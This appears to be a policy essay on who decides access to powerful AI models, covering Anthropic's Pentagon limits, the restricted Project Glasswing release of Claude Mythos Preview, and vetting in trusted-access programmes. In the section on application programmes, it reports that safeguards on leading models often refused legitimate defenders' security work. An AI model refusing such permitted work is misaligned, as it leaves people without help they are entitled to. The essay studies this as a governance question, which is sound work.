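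This reply is strongest against a company that wants a say in individual operations. A Pentagon official testified that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage rules, and the official was describing an offer to relax those rules. But an executive who grants or refuses exceptions during a battle is still making a military decision. A fixed limit that both sides know before signing is much easier to defend, because officials can weigh it in advance and buy from a competitor if they find it unacceptable.

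The reply is weaker on who must help carry out military policy than on who decides it. Elected officials can have the final say without every company having a duty to supply whatever the policy requires. One supplier's refusal is also a small obstacle to a government that can cancel contracts, invoke emergency laws and issue export orders, as it did over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Critics also argued that Anthropic's limit on surveillance was unnecessary. The Washington Examiner's *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* points out that the government maintained that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, so a contract for "all lawful purposes" already ruled it out. This argument depends on what the law forbids. In March some members of Congress wanted to stop the government from buying Americans' personal information from data brokers without a court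 order. If the government can lawfully buy location and browsing records, it might lawfully use AI to turn them into profiles of millions of people. The Pentagon's wording might allow this profiling, which Anthropic's limit would prohibit.

Private refusal is a weak check on government mainly because it depends on who runs the company. Different executives could refuse uses that the public wants or allow ones that it fears. A competitor can also step in, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic lost its place as a supplier. Refusal stops a government only if every capable supplier refuses, and that would give the companies a power over military policy that is far harder to justify than one company's refusal.

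The designation may make refusal rarer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's request for a rehearing, in which the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. That is the losing side's description of the ruling. But a smaller company that watched Anthropic lose its defence business would have good reason to accept whatever terms the Pentagon offered, and the public would never learn of its doubts.

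Some of the voters who rejected all of Change Research's options wanted Congress to decide when and how the government can use AI companies' technology. A law would answer the objection about unelected executives, because legislators are elected. A law on weapons would probably be popular, since 73% of adults in the survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force. Unlike Anthropic's refusal, a law would also apply to OpenAI and every other supplier.

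## Project Glasswing: a company picks the first users of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations it had chosen, for defensive work only. The announcement came less than six weeks after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic was now deciding who could use a model at all, whereas in the Pentagon dispute it had set limits on one customer.

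### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. The maintainers had fixed the OpenBSD and Linux flaws before Anthropic described them.

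Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, gives these dual-use skills as the main reason for withholding it. According to a footnote, the decision did not come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous models. Anthropic was therefore using its own discretion. The rules would have allowed it to put the model on general sale, and they give outsiders no way to check whether it chose its partners well.

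### Who got access

Anthropic named eleven outside organisations, all American. Nine are technology companies: the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the network equipment maker Cisco, and Apple. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but didn't name them. Together they received up to $100 million in credits for using the model, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic gave another $4 million to open-source security groups. It invited open-source maintainers to apply through an existing scheme, but announced no comparable route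 for anyone else.

The government had blacklisted Anthropic, but by mid-April federal agencies were asking to use the model and the White House was discussing terms with the company, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). By the end of the month the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the department that had barred Anthropic from defence work, was using it, The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reports.

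Anthropic then wanted to add about 70 companies, for a total of 120, but White House officials objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). They reportedly doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve so many. An Anthropic spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "Compute is not a constraint" and that talks with the government about new partners were continuing.

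On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, without naming them. Many work in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Samsung and NATO were reportedly included (9to5Mac, *Project Glasswing is growing ahead of Mythos-class model releases*, 2026), and The Free Press Journal listed India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries. In October Anthropic moved the members into one tier of a larger programme that security professionals can apply to join.

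Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) contains the closest thing to published selection criteria. New partners had to meet the company's security requirements, which it did not spell out. A successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

This is a sensible way to protect many people while giving access to few users. Fixing a widely used program also protects the customers of a bank that Anthropic turned down, if the bank installs the update. But the measure favours global software companies over national institutions. Britain has about 70 million people, so even a flaw that exposed all of them would fall short of 100 million. The figure also describes the partners Anthropic had already chosen, so a water company with 90 million customers could not tell from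 it whether it would be refused.

Anthropic acknowledged in the same post that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations were in the programme, or at most one for every thousand likely to need those tools.

### Who was left out

European institutions spent the spring asking for access to Mythos. In late April, Germany's central bank called on the EU to demand access, arguing that European banks could not otherwise test their systems against an attacker with a similar model, according to The Next Web. Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that by mid-May the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering its own cyber model to the Commission, businesses and governments.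 George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with governments, said that "AI labs like ours shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety", a statement that also reflected badly on Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor.

Anthropic did not help its case by declining to meet members of the European Parliament in early May, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, as IAPP noted. It later appeared before a parliamentary committee on 14 July, according to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

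Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the cybersecurity agency ENISA was the first EU body to be offered access. A month later the Commission said the invitation had still not led to access, following a US export order that month, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

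Some observers put much of the blame on Europe. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Schaefer, suggested Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers and the smallest risk of a leak. He called the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said Britain's AI Security Institute had a proven record. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argued that Europe had legal authority but no testing body that companies and security agencies trusted.

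That may explain why a British government institute fared better than a European one, but it does not explain why big British banks lacked access. In July only a very small number of banks in Britain had it, mainly the UK operations of American lenders, Harriet Rees, a government-appointed adviser, told Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. Big British lenders had no date for getting it. Britain already had the trusted institute that Europe lacked, and a bank does not need a record of evaluating AI models to repair its own systems.

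By July, however, the American government was also restricting access, so Anthropic was not solely responsible for the delay. The company chose an all-American list of named partners in April. The White House resisted additions from late April and formally restricted access from June. The French MEP Stéphanie Yon-Courtin objected to a Europe in which "Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see", an objection that would apply even if Anthropic had wanted to give every French bank access.

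Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of members of a private online forum had gained access without permission on launch day and had used the model regularly since. They had not used it for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems and had no evidence that anything had spread beyond them.

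The incident somewhat supports keeping the group small, because every additional organisation is another possible source of leaks. But it reportedly happened through one of Anthropic's own contractors, so refusing access to a German bank would not have prevented it.

### The case for Anthropic deciding

Anthropic knew the model best. Its staff had used an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Government bodies and other outside testers examined the model because Anthropic gave them access. Officials in most countries could not have judged the danger without the company's help.

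This knowledge is a good reason to trust the company's judgement that the model was too dangerous for general release, but it is less useful for deciding which kinds of user should qualify. A company can know how well its model breaks into Linux without knowing whether an American bank or a German one needs the model more urgently. Bank supervisors and national cyber agencies are likely to know more about that.

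Speed mattered too. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. By that forecast, waiting a month for a committee would have used up between a twelfth and a sixth of the defenders' head start. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argued in June that one company's restraint works only until someone else builds the same thing.

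The argument from speed is strongest for the first few weeks. Eight weeks passed between the launch and the June expansion, and Anthropic could have published draft criteria and invited objections while the existing partners kept working. The company consulted its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, but organisations still waiting for access had no draft to comment on.

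No law gave the decision to anyone else. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, published in late April, argues that no regulator could have required Anthropic to withhold the model and no government could have stopped it from releasing one. The EU's AI Act obliged the company to reduce serious risks but did not specify by how much, and the EU could not enforce that duty until August. California and New York had passed laws requiring developers to disclose what their most powerful models can do, but neither state's regulators could halt a release. The claim about governments proved too strong for the United States, which used export controls against later Anthropic models in June, although nobody had yet used them that way in April.

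Anthropic's alternatives in April were also worse. General release would have given attackers the model on the same day as defenders. Keeping it entirely private would have left thousands of flaws for others to find. Having the US government distribute it would have meant relying on an administration that Anthropic was suing.

An institution passes Buchanan and Keohane's test if no feasible alternative would provide significantly better benefits. In April, Anthropic had a good case that it passed. That case weakened once Anthropic had time to add public criteria and an outside reviewer to the same restricted release.

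By June the programme's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as serious or critical, but Anthropic described checking, disclosing and repairing flaws as the new bottleneck. It is unclear from this total whether a different set of partners would have protected more people.

### The case against

The main complaint is that Anthropic made a decision of public importance under rules that nobody outside the company had agreed to. In 2024, Kembery and Reed had asked developers to commit in advance to when they would grant access to particular groups. Anthropic announced its choice of partners and its reasons on the same day. Eight weeks later, it gave a fuller description of who qualified. Neither announcement gives the number of organisations Anthropic turned down or a way for them to appeal.

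This secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the company favoured its business partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude through their cloud services, and Anthropic had recent deals for computing capacity with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. These companies also run or supply much of the world's computing, so an independent panel would probably have admitted them too. A conflict of interest would matter more in close cases. If two medium-sized software firms had applied and one was a large Anthropic customer, outsiders could not have known whether that had affected the decision.

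Selection also brings commercial advantages. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners, so it could look for holes in its systems before most competitors could. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, including to companies that could not use the model themselves. Anthropic gained as well, because partners who came to depend on the model would start paying for it when their credits ran out. It also announced the June expansion the day after disclosing its plans to sell shares. None of this shows that money drove the choices, but outside review exists to check commercial interests like these.

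Other critics worry more about the arrangement than about this company's motives. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies and divert attention from repairing software. The concern about power fits Glasswing better, since the NSA was using the model while European central bankers were publicly asking for it. Glasswing's purpose was to find flaws so that partners could repair them, so the concern about repairs does not fit it well.

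Just Security judged Anthropic's choices reasonable but pointed out that the next company's might not be. Another developer that found the same abilities in its own model would be just as free to release it widely, or to give its investors' companies access first.

Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body that brings together companies and governments might eventually be best suited to do this kind of work. It did not propose that the body choose who gets access, though some later plans would have regulators do so.

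### Should a company favour democracies?

Publishing a criterion would not solve the problem if applying it required political judgements that a company has no standing to make. One possible criterion is democratic resilience, under which a developer would give access in whatever way best helps democracies withstand attack. This sounds uncontroversial and is close to Anthropic's own language, as the company presented the defence of critical software as a priority for democratic states. A developer also has reason to care what governments do with its model. Under the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, companies should avoid contributing to abuses, and a government could use a tool that finds software flaws to break into its opponents' phones.

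To apply the principle, the developer would need a list of democracies. Norway and North Korea are easy to classify. India, which The Free Press Journal lists among the countries that joined Glasswing in June, is harder because scholars disagree about how democratic it is. Published rankings would help only partly, since they use different definitions of democracy and lag behind events.

Suppose two candidates both claim to have won a presidential election, and each asks for the model to protect government networks. The company influences the outcome whatever it does. Giving one of them access helps that side hold on to power. Refusing both helps whichever side already controls the army and the better hackers. Waiting for a court ruling leaves the country's ministries exposed until the ruling comes.

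A country can also stop being democratic after the company gives it access. If an elected government begins jailing journalists, somebody at the company has to decide how many arrests would justify withdrawing access. Cutting off the whole country would harm hospital patients who had no part in the arrests. To cut off only the government, the company would have to work out which hospitals, banks and telephone networks the government controls.

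A powerful authoritarian neighbour could threaten a small democracy until it shared its access to the model, and the developer would have to predict whether the democracy would give in. Refusing access for that reason would leave a democracy less protected because it had a dangerous neighbour, which is the opposite of the principle's purpose.

The principle would also apply to the United States. In February Anthropic refused to let the American government use Claude for mass surveillance of its citizens, and by late April an American intelligence agency was using Mythos Preview. Anthropic was seeking the White House's support to admit new partners, which would make it hard for the company to rule that the White House had become a threat to democracy.

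A developer could avoid many of these judgements by using an existing list, such as the members of a military alliance or the countries to which its government allows sensitive exports. Banks do something similar when they check customers against official sanctions lists. Public officials would then have decided which states qualify, and the company would be like Shevlane's shopkeeper, who checks a customer's age but does not set the legal minimum. The argument therefore counts against letting companies decide which governments deserve protection, but not against letting them vet applicants.

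It does not follow that one government should decide for everyone. Americans can vote out an administration that draws up a bad list. For the customers of a French bank, who have no vote in the US, moving the decision from San Francisco to Washington replaces one decision-maker they did not choose with another.

### Serving credible defenders

A simpler rule would ignore forms of government and give access first to credible defenders. In cyber security, these might be organisations that maintain software other people rely on, have a record of repairing it promptly, and can keep the model secure. An outside auditor could check much of this. The rule would easily admit the Linux Foundation and exclude a company with a history of ignoring reported flaws. Glasswing's partners look roughly like the organisations it would select.

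The rule works well for comparing similar applicants, such as two maintainers of open-source software, but is much less help in choosing between a cloud company and a national cyber agency. An American developer may think first of the companies that run systems its own customers use. Someone in a smaller country may consider their government's security agency the most credible defender, because it protects the tax office and the power grid. Both are reasonable uses of the word "defender", so a company that picks one is deciding whose systems to protect first.

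Many capable defenders are also attackers. The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and a foreign government could reasonably object to calling it a defender. Anthropic limited partners to cybersecurity work in its terms and described the purpose as defensive only. Outsiders would struggle to check whether an intelligence agency used the model only for defense.

The word "credible" is also a problem if it means having a proven record, because the rule then favours organisations that have already had access to advanced models. The EU's AI Office was unproven partly because it was new, and it could hardly prove itself on models it was not allowed to test. A developer could address this by offering newcomers limited, supervised access, but it would first have to decide that they deserved it.

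Choosing credible defenders is still the better rule for a company acting alone, because most of its decisions then depend largely on things a security engineer can assess. The company must still decide how to rank people who depend on different systems, a political question that engineers have no special authority to settle. Counting everyone equally would favour the cloud company with a billion users, while guaranteeing each country some protection would admit Estonia's cyber agency sooner.

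### What the public thinks

No pollster appears to have asked people whether Anthropic was right to withhold Mythos Preview, or whether it should have chosen the partners. The Anthropic Public Record came too early to cover it. The AI Policy Institute mentioned the restricted release as background in its June report but did not ask voters about it.

In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation reported a related survey of 750 Republican voters. In it, 81% said the federal government should be able to delay a release if national security experts found a serious cyber or biological threat, and 82% agreed that "Big Tech companies" building powerful AI should not be allowed to police themselves. People who hold both views might be glad that Anthropic delayed general release but dislike that it acted alone.

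Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about a later dispute between Anthropic and the government over whether a model was safe. Thirty per cent trusted the government more to judge, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% did not know enough to have an opinion. Asked who should have the final say in such disputes in general, 49% chose the government and 15% chose AI companies.

Those answers concern who should judge a model's safety. Someone could want the government to judge safety and still prefer that engineers choose which software maintainers get the model first. The surveys also covered only Americans, whose country Glasswing favoured. A poll of people in Britain or Germany, whose banks were waiting for access, would be a harder test of whether the public accepts a company's choice of partners.

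## Programmes that users can apply to

Most organisations that wanted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had no way to apply for it. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic both ran access programmes for security professionals with published requirements, and Anthropic had started one for biologists. A small security firm can now find out what evidence it needs without knowing anyone at the developer, but it still depends on the developer to write the rules, judge its application and reconsider a refusal.

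These programmes exist because safeguards block honest work as well as attacks. The leading models often refused requests from many defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Under the programmes, developers relax the safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked.

### OpenAI's objection to deciding centrally

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and expanded it on 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised to use "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, and to automate them over time. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while Glasswing had about 50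 organisations. OpenAI also argued against restricting models with cyber capabilities to a limited group of approved partners, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*.

OpenAI's approach was closer to Anthropic's than this language suggests. In the same post, OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, quotes a TechCrunch headline from the time: "After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too."

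OpenAI still decides centrally in the sense that it sets the conditions and judges whether each applicant meets them. Checking a passport is fairly objective, but OpenAI also weighs "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which raises the question of whose defence matters most, as Glasswing did for Anthropic.

### What applicants have to show

OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October. The higher tiers are for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, and for red teams, which imitate real attackers.

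| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies, governments | Reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to attacks |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses and other enterprises | Penetration testing, developing exploits, advanced research |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, confirming flaws, responding to attacks |
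| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, developing exploits and offensive tools |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. Before they can verify their identity, OpenAI requires them to secure their account with a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. The identity check includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Companies apply through an administrator, and OpenAI may ask about their security skills and what they plan to do. Neither completing every step nor signing a commercial contract guarantees approval.

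Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives more detail about the evidence applicants supply. To apply for Defense Access, an individual supplies photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, while an organisation supplies its registration details and confirms that it has basic security controls. All applicants describe their security work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

Red Team Access takes about two weeks, or longer when demand is high, and requires proof of competence. A testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without one can still apply if it has all of the following:

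- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- two testers with professional certificates
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

This list of requirements is much closer to what Kembery and Reed asked for in 2024 than anything Anthropic published about Glasswing. A firm can check for itself whether it meets each of most of the requirements before applying, and a journalist could check whether Anthropic had admitted a firm that plainly failed them. Meeting the requirements does not guarantee approval here either, so the list limits whom Anthropic can admit more than whom it can refuse.

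For Specialized Access, applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. A French grid operator that wants the strongest tools for testing its own network must therefore satisfy an American company and, apparently, American officials. In October, Anthropic was moving Glasswing's members, which it had picked privately, into this tier without making them seek approval again for its current models, so they skipped a review that every later applicant has to pass.

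### What approval unlocks

The tiers that individuals can join unlock far less than the others. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced attack techniques, such as chaining several exploits or getting past a login. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

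OpenAI built that test around the work that Daybreak Red is for, so it is weak evidence of how much Blue helps someone who analyses malware. But Blue is of almost no use to an independent researcher who needs a working exploit to convince a software company that a flaw is real. OpenAI also relaxes the safeguards on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, only for Red users. Red users need a further approval to use its most capable cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber.

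Anthropic gives individuals more access. Every tier includes Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes it as the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2, with different safeguards. Eight months after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to partners it chose, an individual bug hunter with a passport and a paid plan can apply for its successor and may get an answer in two days. Only organisations with Red Team Access can use it to develop exploits.

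Many people who need protection have nobody qualified to use these tools. Anthropic lets approved security firms apply to use the model on their customers' behalf, as long as the customers see only finished reports or repaired code. A rural hospital could benefit this way without passing vetting itself. OpenAI limits Daybreak to a company's internal work but has a separate partner programme for products that serve customers.

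### Monitoring after approval

Approved users give up some privacy and accept limits on their access. Anthropic keeps their data, for 30 days by default with Mythos models, and staff may review conversations that its automated systems flag. Some organisations have exemptions. OpenAI also monitors use and doesn't waive data retention by default. Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access at 25, while OpenAI restricts use to approved purposes.

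OpenAI also shifts legal risk to its customers. If somebody breaks the programme's terms using an approved organisation's login details, the organisation must cover OpenAI's resulting liability to third parties, and the usual limits on what it might owe do not apply. A large bank can absorb that risk more easily than a three-person testing firm, so the contract may deter small applicants before anyone vets them.

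OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that identity and background checks will not prevent all misuse, and presents them as one safeguard among several. Having other safeguards is a reason to vet less strictly, because a developer that can monitor users and cut off their access can admit some applicants it is unsure about. This argument is weaker for the highest tiers, where a user could obtain a working exploit in one session and keep it after losing access.

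### Access for biologists

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program covers the other main dual-use capability. When ordinary users ask Fable 5.1 about life sciences research and development, Anthropic's safeguards pass the question to a different model. Approved scientists can instead use a Mythos model whose biology safeguards allow professional research, while its other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September 2026, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 then. By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Neither announcement explains what a biologist must prove to be approved.

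OpenAI's equivalent, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is narrower. It is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI calls this a conservative approach and admits that its standard safeguards hinder some researchers doing beneficial work. The terms in OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* limit use to "legitimate, beneficial, and institutionally authorized" research, and an independent biologist has no institution to give that authorisation.

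### What happens to a refused applicant

Applicants whom OpenAI turns down can try again if the verification screen offers another attempt. Otherwise, support staff cannot overturn the decision or give details of the checks behind it. When a technical fault led OpenAI to remove some Daybreak Blue users, the company apologised and told them to reapply under its current requirements, but did not promise to restore their access.

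A security researcher wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, that OpenAI's programme rejected their application even though they had passed the identity check. Support said it had no way to escalate the case. Anthropic's programme had approved the same person instantly. AppSec Santa describes a similarly smooth experience with Anthropic, whose safeguards blocked a request in the morning and whose programme approved the author that afternoon. The forum post shows that the two companies can reach opposite conclusions about the same person, though two anecdotes can't establish which company makes more mistakes.

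Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days and suggests doing so if something has changed or they have stronger evidence. Its programme page describes no appeal. Anthropic's *Identity verification* says the company may consult ID records "to review an appeal", so there is apparently some kind of appeal over identity. An applicant refused because Anthropic considers their work unsuitable, rather than over their identity, seems able only to reapply to Anthropic.

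Anthropic used to say more about why it might refuse. As it stood in late October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page listed five considerations:

1. Whether the organisation's main business is defence.
2. Whether Anthropic can confirm who the organisation is.
3. The legal environment it operates in, including the risk that somebody could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to share access.
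4. Whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.
5. Which tier it wants.

By early December, Anthropic had removed the list from the page and added detailed evidence requirements. Applicants could now see in more detail what to submit, but not why good evidence might not be enough. Anthropic may still consider the factors on the list. If it does, a firm in a country whose government can seize its systems could meet every published requirement and be rejected without ever finding out why.

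### Why most refusals could be mistakes

Suppose 100,000 people apply to a programme and 100 of them are malicious. The vetting is good, catching 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refusing only 5% of the rest.

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Refused | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Admitted | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |

The vetting admits ten malicious users and refuses 4,995 legitimate ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 refusals, or 1.8%, are correct. Legitimate applicants so outnumber malicious ones that wrongly refusing a small share of them produces far more refusals than correctly refusing most of the malicious ones. Even if the vetting wrongly refused only 1% of legitimate applicants, more than nine in ten refusals would be mistakes.

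The result depends on how rare malicious applicants are. If they made up 1% of applicants instead of 0.1%, about 15% of refusals would be correct. No developer can know the true share, because developers never learn the intentions of most people they turn away.

Vetting is still useful in this example. It cuts the number of malicious users from 100 to 10, and one criminal with a powerful hacking tool might do more damage than thousands of refused researchers would have prevented. Refused applicants can also still use the general models. But a refusal here is very weak evidence that someone is dangerous, so the company has little basis for treating refused applicants as suspects and good reason to reconsider their cases.

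Appeals would help many of the legitimate users who were refused, but would also admit more malicious ones. Suppose all 5,085 refused applicants appeal, and a reviewer reverses 80% of the mistaken refusals but is fooled by 10% of the malicious applicants. Another 3,996 legitimate users get in, along with nine malicious ones, which raises the number of malicious users from 10 to 19. About one in 445 of those admitted on appeal is malicious, compared with roughly one in 9,500 of those admitted the first time. Appeals therefore need a more careful reviewer than the original applications did, and the company might limit people who win an appeal to a lower tier at first.

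Letting people reapply is a remedy that is easier to provide, but it works well only against random errors. A second attempt will probably succeed if a blurred photo caused the refusal, but a researcher refused for having no professional certificate will usually still have none a week later. Reapplying can also help persistent criminals. If malicious applicants had an independent 10% chance on each attempt, more than half would get in within seven tries. The true figure should be lower because the company can check earlier applications.

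Appeals also help the company find applicants it wrongly refused. It discovers mistaken admissions when users misbehave, but it does not discover a mistaken refusal unless somebody re-examines the decision. Without appeals, or at least a review of a random sample of refusals, a company trying to reduce its errors would learn mainly from mistaken admissions, which would make it stricter.

### Who is likely to be refused

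Errors in vetting are unlikely to fall evenly. The programme pages give no refusal rates, but the requirements suggest which legitimate applicants will struggle.

Independent researchers usually cannot apply for the higher tiers at either company, however skilled they are. OpenAI makes some exceptions but offers no way to apply for one. Researchers who normally publish security work under a pseudonym must also disclose their legal identity to a private company.

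A testing firm founded six months ago cannot use Anthropic's route for smaller firms, which requires a year of registration. It can still qualify by finding a flaw and getting public credit for it, which rewards skill more than age. The certificates Anthropic accepts from other testers cost money and take time to get, and they are easier to get in some countries than in others.

Foreign applicants face obstacles that they cannot overcome by providing more evidence. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and OpenAI says it cannot approve accounts there under its current identity and eligibility requirements. Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to American organisations first. In its October list, Anthropic counted a country's legal environment against applicants. This has a rational basis, since a government that can seize a company's computers can also take over its access to the model, but it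 may exclude a researcher who is defending a hospital against that government.

### What happened with made-to-order DNA

Companies that manufacture DNA have had to identify legitimate users for much longer than AI companies have. A laboratory orders a genetic sequence online, and the company makes and ships it. Most orders are harmless, but some sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus or toxin. In 2009 several leading manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol for screening orders and customers.

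In 2010 the US government also issued voluntary guidance, which advised companies to verify each customer's identity, check them against official lists of banned parties, and watch for warning signs such as evasiveness about their affiliation or unusual demands for secrecy. It also advised companies to compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms. If the customer or the sequence raised a concern, the company was advised to find out more about the customer, the final user and the purpose before filling the order.

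Mistaken refusals are less of a problem here because most customers pass light checks, and the company investigates closely only when an order looks dangerous or a customer looks suspicious. The company also asks questions before it refuses, which gives the customer something like a hearing. AI developers partly copy this approach by requiring more evidence for higher tiers of access, and Anthropic may ask an applicant for more information before deciding.

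DNA suppliers have largely treated customers as legitimate if a recognised institution vouches for them. A university biosafety officer, for example, can confirm who a researcher is and what the order is for. OpenAI's biology terms take the same approach. It suits biology, where dangerous work normally takes place in laboratories that have such officers, though it excludes amateurs and community laboratories. It suits cyber security less well because people working alone find many serious flaws, so the cyber programmes have had to admit individuals based on their own ID.

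The official definition of a legitimate customer did not make screening compulsory. A company that screened carefully could lose business to one that did not, and a refused customer could try another company. In August 2024, the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* described American oversight as a mixture of law, guidance and self-governance. Apart from a programme covering certain dangerous organisms and toxins, no overarching law had enforceable penalties.

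A White House framework published that year instead required institutions with federal research money to buy DNA only from companies that screen, which gave manufacturers a commercial reason to comply. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. American rules on screening customers were still unsettled sixteen years after manufacturers agreed on their protocol.

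AI developers have not yet agreed on a shared standard, as the manufacturers did in 2009. OpenAI and Anthropic each set their own tiers and decide what evidence is sufficient, as the researcher on OpenAI's forum discovered. Someone wrongly refused by one company can therefore apply to the other, but so can a criminal. A shared standard would remove the criminal's second chance, but a single mistaken rule could then exclude someone from both companies' models, which makes an independent appeal more important.

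### Whether published rules make the decision legitimate

Published rules improve on hand-picking. Applicants know what they must show, two similar firms can compare how a company treated them, and outsiders can hold the company to its rules. Buchanan and Keohane ask that an institution's conduct match its declared procedures. Nobody could apply that test to Anthropic's choice of Glasswing's first partners, because the company had declared no procedure for it.

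The rules do much less to provide the other parts of procedural fairness. OpenAI does not explain its verification decisions, Anthropic removed its general explanation for refusals, and neither company's programme page offers applicants an independent review of complaints. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Each company could fix much of this without waiting for a law, for instance by paying an outside reviewer and agreeing to follow their rulings.

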